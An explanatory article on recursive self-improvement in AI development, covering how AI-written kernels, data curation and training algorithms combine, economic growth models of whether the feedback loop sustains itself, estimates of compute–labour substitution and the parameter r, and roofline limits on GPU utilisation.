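# Recursive self-improvement across hardware, data and algorithmic levels

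## The three levels at which AI can speed up AI development

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs when AI improves the development of AI, and the improved AI then contributes more to the next round. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It became practical in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their models to write code, prepare data and run experiments for the next models. AI can speed up this work at three levels: the low-level code that runs on existing chips, the data a model learns from, and the algorithms that train it. A gain at any level makes the next model cheaper or better. These gains may not continue, because chips have a maximum speed, the supply of human text is finite, and a training technique that works on a small model may do little for a large one.

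### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts long before the large training run. Researchers test ideas on small models that use a tiny fraction of the final model's compute, and drop the ideas that don't help. Compute for these experiments is scarce, so someone has to decide how to divide it among ideas. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns that job to research scientists, who also form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them from crashing, look for efficiency gains and collect datasets.

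The next level is data. Engineers gather text and code from the web and elsewhere, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. The result is a long stream of tokens, the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. AI already does part of this work. According to Toner and colleagues, companies use language models to assess and filter training data at massive scale. Models can also write or rewrite training text to produce synthetic data.

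In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The hardware level matters most in this stage, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. A model's arithmetic consists of a modest number of operations, such as matrix multiplication, and a small program called a kernel carries out each operation on the chip. An inefficient kernel leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory. Parallelism, the division of one training run among many chips, also causes waste because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Engineers measure the combined effect of both kinds of waste with utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the run turns into useful work.

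Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. The data at this stage are largely tasks, each with a verifier, which is a check outside the model, such as a test suite, that determines whether an attempt succeeded. An employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such training environments, far more than he could have built alone. Kernels matter here too, because the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts to learn from.

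Both stages use training algorithms, which include the model's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of examples, and the reinforcement-learning method. Better chips would also help, and Toner and colleagues count chip design as AI research. But new chips have to be manufactured, while a company can improve kernels, data and algorithms using the machines it already owns.

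### How gains multiply, and when they don't

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. On a given set of chips it is a simple product:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak rate per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

To predict how much those operations will improve a model, researchers use a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data and compute. They fit it to small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that such laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

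A scaling law gives a baseline for measuring improvements. If a new method needs 80 units of compute to reach the loss that the old recipe reached with 100, its compute multiplier is 1.25. Many such improvements together raise algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The paper reports that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. That is roughly 2.5x a year. Under this definition, better data also counts as algorithmic efficiency, because it reduces the compute needed for a given result.

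Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors over the past decade: 1.5x from hardware that does more per dollar, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. This estimate has large uncertainty. They also cite an estimate of 6x a year for algorithms, which would raise the product above 22.

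A small invented example shows how the three levels combine. Say a training run takes 100 days on a fixed set of chips. AI-written kernels raise utilisation from 40 to 50 percent, and the same run takes 80 days. Better-chosen data then let the model reach the same loss with a fifth less computation, which brings it to 64 days. A better training algorithm saves another fifth, and the run ends after 51.2 days. Each step is a gain of 1.25x, and together they come to 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.95x. (Strictly, the kernels leave the number of operations unchanged and only get through them faster, so their gain shows up in chip time.)

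The gains multiply only if each one remains when the others are applied. Suppose the data filter removes text that is too easy for the model to learn much from, and the new algorithm gets its gain by skipping exactly that text. Each gives 1.25x alone, but together they also give only 1.25x, so the run still takes 64 days. Gains can even cancel each other. A new architecture may need a fifth fewer operations but depend on kernels that nobody has tuned yet, and if utilisation drops back from 50 to 40 percent as a result, the run is no faster than before the change.

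Gains also shrink when a speedup covers only part of the work. A kernel that doubles the speed of an operation taking up half of a run's time makes the whole run only 1.33x faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it applies to organisations as well. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that human code review became a new bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code moving through the company.

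### One-off gains and loops

AI can improve a product without improving AI development. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes make a service more reliable but do not in themselves make the next model cheaper to train.

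When AI writes a faster training kernel, it improves AI development, but the gain may be a one-off. In that case, the company saves some chip time on every later run, and progress continues from a higher level at the old pace.

The process becomes a loop only if the model produced by the more efficient run is also better at finding the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) formalizes this condition as positive "recursive gain", which a system shows when it helps build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a larger one with the same resources. On this account, RSI requires such gains to continue across a whole sequence of systems.

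The invented training run shows why one good round is weak evidence of a loop. The first round gave 1.95x. Suppose that, with the easy improvements gone, the same effort from the same workforce would give only 1.5x in the second round. If the new model is a good enough researcher to bring the gain back up to 1.95x, and each later model does the same, progress is steady, with the same factor every round. If the models more than make up the shortfall, progress speeds up. If they make up less, progress fades out even though AI contributes at every step. Growth models express this balance between better researchers and harder problems as a formal condition.

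The chain can also break if a change to one component does not improve a system's general research ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it need not, and that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. For example, an agent could become superb at writing kernels without getting any better at choosing data. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility, in which capabilities may improve quickly on specific optimisation tasks but lag on other kinds of algorithmic improvement, which would then slow the loop.

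According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI agents, current systems work best when a fixed outside evaluator decides what counts as better. The essay calls a system "recursive" only if its tests also get harder from round to round while staying independent of the system. Kernels suit a fixed outside evaluator well because a timer and a correctness check settle most questions. A verifier for the choice of a research direction is much harder to find.

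### From Good to the present definitions

In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of research need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some input other than intelligence runs short. In 2010, David Chalmers identified the premise missing from Good's argument, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (reprinted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Much of the present dispute is about whether anything like this thesis is true of AI research.

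The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's argument in writings from 2001 onwards, popularised and probably coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). He used it more narrowly than most people do now. *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* reports that in 2008 he meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is thinking with. The essay objects to applying the term whenever AI automates AI research. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls Yudkowsky's version "hard" RSI and the replacement of human researchers by AI researchers "easy" RSI. Work at the three levels is easy RSI, because a better kernel, dataset or optimiser goes into a successor and doesn't change the model that produced it.

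The term has since taken on more meanings. In a note, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that people use it to mean any feedback from model capabilities to model improvement, feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or fully autonomous development. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses it in that sense. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the METR note, avoid the term in their models and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

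| What people mean by RSI | Who uses this meaning | Can people still do part of the work? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to AI development | Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among those METR lists | Yes | Already happening |
| Full automation of AI development | Anthropic, AISI | No | Not reached |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues, in place of the term RSI | Yes, if their number need not grow | Open; a rough calibration from September 2026 put the feedback below the threshold |

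Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Progress could slow in a laboratory with no human researchers if each discovery required more resources than the last. It could also accelerate while a fixed group of people chose every project, if the AI systems carrying out the projects improved quickly enough.

As of late November 2026, according to AISI, AI agents at the companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

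### What kinds of evidence exist

Growth models show whether a loop would accelerate under stated assumptions. They are useful for identifying which quantities matter, but their results are only as reliable as their inputs. Limit calculations need fewer assumptions. For example, utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so a run that already achieves 40 percent can gain at most 2.5x from faster execution of the same operations on the same chips. Such a limit does not show how close AI will get to it, or how soon.

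Controlled experiments show what AI can do on a task with a fixed starting point and a fixed verifier. With each new release, Anthropic gives its model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Every model gets the same task, so their results can be compared fairly. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, since its size depends so much on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

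Historical measurements of algorithmic efficiency cover many years of progress, but people did most of the work, and training compute was growing rapidly at the time. Nobody has observed how algorithmic progress changes when compute stops growing.

Company records are the most direct evidence because they concern actual frontier development. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. An outside assessor with access to a company can get better evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from about 1.3x to 3x. A figure for a whole company captures overlaps and bottlenecks that an experiment on a single kernel misses, but it makes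 it harder to tell how much of the change is due to AI and how much to more chips or staff.

Researchers' estimates of their own speedup, and forecasts by people in the field, cover things that nobody has measured yet. Developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so their estimates should be adjusted downward. Forecasters also interpret the same facts differently. Most participants in the Georgetown workshop expected companies to use more AI in their research, but they disagreed on whether progress would then accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation will settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

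## What growth models say about when the loop sustains itself

A growth model makes assumptions about AI research explicit by expressing each one as a number. Cunningham and colleagues build theirs in steps, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### From the Jones model to the core loop

In Jones's model, two things determine how fast a technology improves: the number of researchers, $L$, and the level the technology has already reached, $A$. For AI, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ is the amount it gains per year. Economists often write the relation as

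$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

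The exponent on $A$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that results from a 1 percent change in an input. If it is 0.4, a 1 percent increase in efficiency makes the yearly improvement only 0.4 percent larger, so efficiency grows more slowly in percentage terms. With a fixed number of researchers, growth speeds up only if the elasticity exceeds 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past progress alone does not reach the threshold. This is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

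The next step adds AI capability, $C$. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce capability, and capability joins human labour in producing further improvements. Efficiency now affects its own growth by two routes: directly, as in Jones's model, and through what the paper calls the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs if the routes add up to more than 1:

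$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In this example, the direct elasticity is still 0.4. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 percent. The core loop therefore adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total elasticity of 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months.

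If the models were twice as useful to research, the 0.8 would become 1.6 and the total would rise to 1.2. The first four doublings would then take 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If the elasticities never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 93 months, which is the mathematical version of an intelligence explosion. Since that is physically impossible, there is good reason to expect the elasticities to change at some point.

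Progress below and above the threshold looks much alike at first, with a fourfold gain taking 25.8 months below it and 22.4 months above it. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a model in which improvements take time to lead to better research, and similarly concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop has become self-amplifying. A company can progress quickly below the threshold by adding chips and staff, so even the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could fall on either side of it.

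### Where the three levels enter the model

Algorithm design raises $A$ directly. Data enters as a separate input to capability. Faster kernels and better parallelism let the same chips do more work, which stretches the compute for training the final model, the compute for experiments, and the inference compute that runs the AI researchers themselves. (The boundaries are loose. Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as an example of a sub-algorithm, and better data also counts towards $A$.)

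Faster kernels can drive a loop for a while, because they free compute for a better model, which may write still faster kernels. But utilisation cannot pass 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such ceilings to produce "growth spurts", in which the total elasticity rises above 1 for a time and then falls back.

A spurt can also end without reaching a ceiling if AI improves only one of two processes that training needs. Suppose each accounts for half of a run's cost. At first, a 1 percent gain in one process yields a 0.5 percent gain overall. Once AI has made that process ten times cheaper, the whole run is 1.8 times cheaper, and a further 1 percent gain in the process yields only 0.09 percent overall. This is Amdahl's law again, expressed as a falling elasticity. Progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

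A shortage of data weakens the link from algorithms to capability, because a better algorithm can do little for a model that has nothing useful to learn from. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that most algorithmic progress works as if it added data, which would ease the shortage. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress *is* data progress. If he is right, the loop depends on a continuing supply of better data. Filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time boost, but AI may be able to keep producing new reinforcement-learning tasks.

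Algorithm design has its own bottlenecks. People may still be needed to choose what to work on. The AI systems doing the research need inference compute to run and experimental compute to test their ideas. Some ideas may also help only in training runs larger than a company can afford. Experimental compute is the most debated bottleneck, because a shortage of it could stop the loop even if AI did all the thinking.

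### Whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute

Economists call two inputs substitutes when plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements when the scarce one holds everything back. A CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers the whole range with one parameter, σ. With $E$ for experimental compute, $L$ for labour by people and AI, and γ for the weight on compute, research effort is

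$$F = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If the inputs have equal weight and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed, the rise in research effort depends on σ. When σ is 2, effort rises 266-fold. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, and effort rises 32-fold, with more labour still raising it further. When σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could raise it past 2x.

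The ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up AI software progress by at most a factor of about 30. That would rule out an endless explosion, but the speedup would still be enormous.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for a loop that runs on software alone, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. Suppose the effect of past progress is again 0.4, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. With σ above 1, AI labour counts in full, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress explodes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, AI labour counts by half, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows.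 With σ below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, so AI labour eventually adds nothing and the total falls to 0.4. An explosion would then require past progress alone to have an elasticity above 1. If it did, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. The data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that could easily swap employees for compute should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, so the size of the response gives σ. This assumes that companies minimise their costs and that AI did no significant share of the research before 2025.

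Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then tried a second specification, because experiments may have to grow with frontier models to be informative about them. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute (times a constant for what researchers can learn from smaller runs). The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

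Both results come from the same purchases. Measured per operation, compute got cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. Measured per frontier experiment, the price of compute rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly, yet companies still shifted spending towards it. Buyers who shift spending towards something as its relative price rises probably can't easily replace it, so the second specification finds that compute and labour are complements.

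The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, a press report of 1:3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second specification, this fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would leave the estimate of σ unchanged unless the true ratio drifted over the decade. The substitutes result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the first specification gave a σ of 0.89, slightly on the complements side.

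Even if σ is below 1, better algorithms may get around the bottleneck. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result also halves the compute needed for each experiment, so a fixed stock of chips supports twice as many experiments and twice as much AI labour. Because both inputs grow together, it no longer matters how well one replaces the other. But this requires experiments at a fixed capability level to stay informative. If researchers always have to test near the frontier, better algorithms raise the frontier and the capability that experiments must reach in equal proportion, so the number of useful experiments does not change.

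### The parameter r

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and his co-authors reduce much of this question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once (λ/β in Jones's notation). Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round supplies more than enough research effort for the next, so the threshold for the loop to sustain itself is *r* = 1.

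*r* is attractive because it can be estimated from historical data. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The research group Epoch AI calls this the conventional test in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, but objects that limits on parallel research could delay an explosion that the test predicts. The historical data come from years when frontier companies doubled or tripled their staff annually, and include no case of a research workforce growing a thousandfold overnight.

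Tadepalli collects the published estimates, which fall on both sides of 1:

| Estimate by | Basis | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several software domains | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
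| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the inference compute needed for a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, since the work so far rests on flawed data and models. The historical gains also came while training runs were growing. If some of those gains depended on that growth, *r* at fixed compute is lower than these figures.

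Tadepalli's own objection is that the model behind *r* treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits *r* into efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The tasks left to humans limit progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour more thinly across tasks. An explosion needs the returns for both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

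The efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. If research work divides into short and long tasks as the paper assumes, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. That gives a capability return of 3.45.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are better evidence that much of the uncertainty comes from the pace of efficiency progress. None of the fifth with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so a simulated explosion doesn't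 address the bottleneck argument.

### The 15 percent threshold and the 9 percent estimate

*r* describes a world in which AI has taken over the research. To ask whether the loop sustains itself at present, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three terms:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research, the same ratio of growth rates that gives *r*. They set it to 1, based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is the response of capability to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Tripling effective compute adds about 7 points on this scale. Nobody has measured the middle term, the response of research effort to capability, so they solve for the value it would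 need.

A year's progress in algorithms triples efficiency and so adds about 7 ECI points. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points also triple research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this growth model it would have to make the company's research at least 15 percent more productive.

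Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that it sped them up about 4x. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. With an estimate of 2.5x a year for pretraining at frontier scale, it rises to 18 percent. The 9 percent is also uncertain because it depends on the 4x speedup, which is very likely an overestimate, as the paper acknowledges. A 2x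 speedup would give 4 percent a point. The 4x also describes engineers' own work, which is only part of what goes into research, and the survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The paper's figures allow another rough check. The response of research effort to capability should equal the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a smarter model helps compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Companies publish almost nothing about this share, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

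The main weakness of the 9 percent figure is that it averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return would be 17 percent, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They review the possible bottlenecks, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

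### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration in AI research need not show up elsewhere. The core loop uses only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. These probably include work that is easy to check, such as optimising code and much of mathematics. The condition for the loop to sustain itself doesn't include broad capabilities, the ones that matter for the wider economy.

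Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches them and whether that fraction shrinks. In the earlier case with a total elasticity of 1.2, if every 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the link to broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Algorithmic progress then keeps accelerating inside the laboratory while growth in broad capabilities slows. This could happen if scaling were enough to surpass humans at optimising algorithms but other kinds of work needed data that nobody had collected.

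The split may not last, because a system that is good only at optimisation could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would spread the gains to work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term.

### Loops through the economy and between organisations

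The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. In practice, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies spend on more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with links between research sectors, so that progress in one field helps the others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors produced a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advanced fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave such loops out of their calibration, partly because the larger ones work more slowly.

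Companies also learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the research productivity that an improvement adds, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements amplify from one generation of models to the next. If three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two, the number for the network is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. The three together then have a self-amplifying loop, although none has one alone. A test of one company could therefore come out below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

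More effort can't remove the limit set by development time, because an improvement helps with research only after it is built into a new model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year development cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers work on it. Amplification also ends once progress gets hard enough, unless a breakthrough makes new kinds of improvement possible. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of laboratories takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to far stronger AI, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, and no one has yet measured how much of one laboratory's progress reaches another.

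## How far faster code can go on fixed hardware

The growth models describe the limits at each level with elasticities that are hard to measure, but engineers can calculate the limit for code on existing chips directly, because every chip has a known peak arithmetic rate. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies use to train models, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format.

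### Why a chip rarely reaches its peak

The peak rate applies only to matrix multiplication, which GPUs do in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. On the H100, these do 16 times as many operations per clock cycle as the general-purpose circuits that handle everything else (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*). A small amount of other work can therefore take a lot of time. When BERT, a Google language model from 2018, was trained, matrix multiplications made up 99.8 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time (NVIDIA, 2026). Even if they had run at the peak rate throughout that time, utilisation could not have passed about 61 percent.

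The Tensor Cores also sit idle when data arrives late from memory or from other chips. Small operations are inefficient because each one takes a fixed time to start. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) reports that a matrix multiplication on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it was. Pedersen and colleagues describe a more trivial cause in a run on 256 H100s, where someone had left on a debugging option that added a slow check to every exchange of data between chips. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

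Code can do little about heat and power limits. When Pedersen and colleagues ran large multiplications continuously on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz. The chip's peak rate assumes 1,830 MHz, so it could reach at most 74 percent of that rate. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, puts the usual maximum for an H100 at 80 to 85 percent of peak.

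### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a kernel. The shortest possible running time is

$$T = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

A well-written kernel loads the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so its running time depends only on whichever takes longer, the loading or the arithmetic. An H100 can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second between its main memory and its arithmetic circuits, and its Tensor Cores can do 989 trillion operations a second. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that a kernel has to do about 295 operations for each byte it moves to keep the Tensor Cores busy.

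A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, falls far short of that. With a billion BF16 numbers in each list, the kernel must read 4 billion bytes, which takes 1.2 milliseconds. The 2 billion operations need only about 0.03 milliseconds, even on the slower general-purpose circuits. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle about 97 percent of the time, so speeding up the arithmetic would not make the kernel faster.

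By contrast, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices is limited by arithmetic rather than memory traffic. It takes 1.1 trillion operations but moves only 0.4 billion bytes, because the chip uses each number thousands of times. The arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds, and the memory traffic at least 0.12. In *AutoKernel*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) measured 1.68 milliseconds for a multiplication of this size with NVIDIA's standard library, so a perfect kernel would be about 1.5x faster.

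Memory-limited work often has more room for improvement, because a programmer can fuse several operations into one kernel and avoid sending intermediate results back to main memory. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, achieved a 2x to 4x speedup by cutting memory traffic this way. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) counts such savings when it uses the roofline formula to set a hardware limit for AI-written kernels.

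Whether a multiplication falls above or below the threshold depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once. The chip has to load a layer's parameters, the numbers the model has learned, whether it processes one token or a thousand. For small batches in BF16, the number of operations per byte is roughly the number of tokens, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to reach the threshold. With 64, it can reach at most 22 percent of its peak speed. This becomes a problem when a company divides a run among more chips, because each chip then gets a smaller piece of work.

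### Dividing a run among chips

There are four main ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them. Take an invented model with 115 billion parameters in 100 blocks of layers, which processes 4 million tokens in each training step. The last column of the table applies the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph to an eight-way split. (The expert row assumes that each block has eight experts and sends each token to one of them.)

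| Form of parallelism | What each of the eight parts holds | What the chips must exchange | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model and an eighth of the tokens | The adjustment to every parameter, once per step | 1.6 trillion |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results for every token, in every block | 134 trillion |
| Pipeline | An eighth of the blocks, in order | Each token's intermediate results, at the boundaries between parts | 0.7 trillion |
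| Expert | One expert from every block | Each token's intermediate results, on the way to its next expert | 8.3 trillion |

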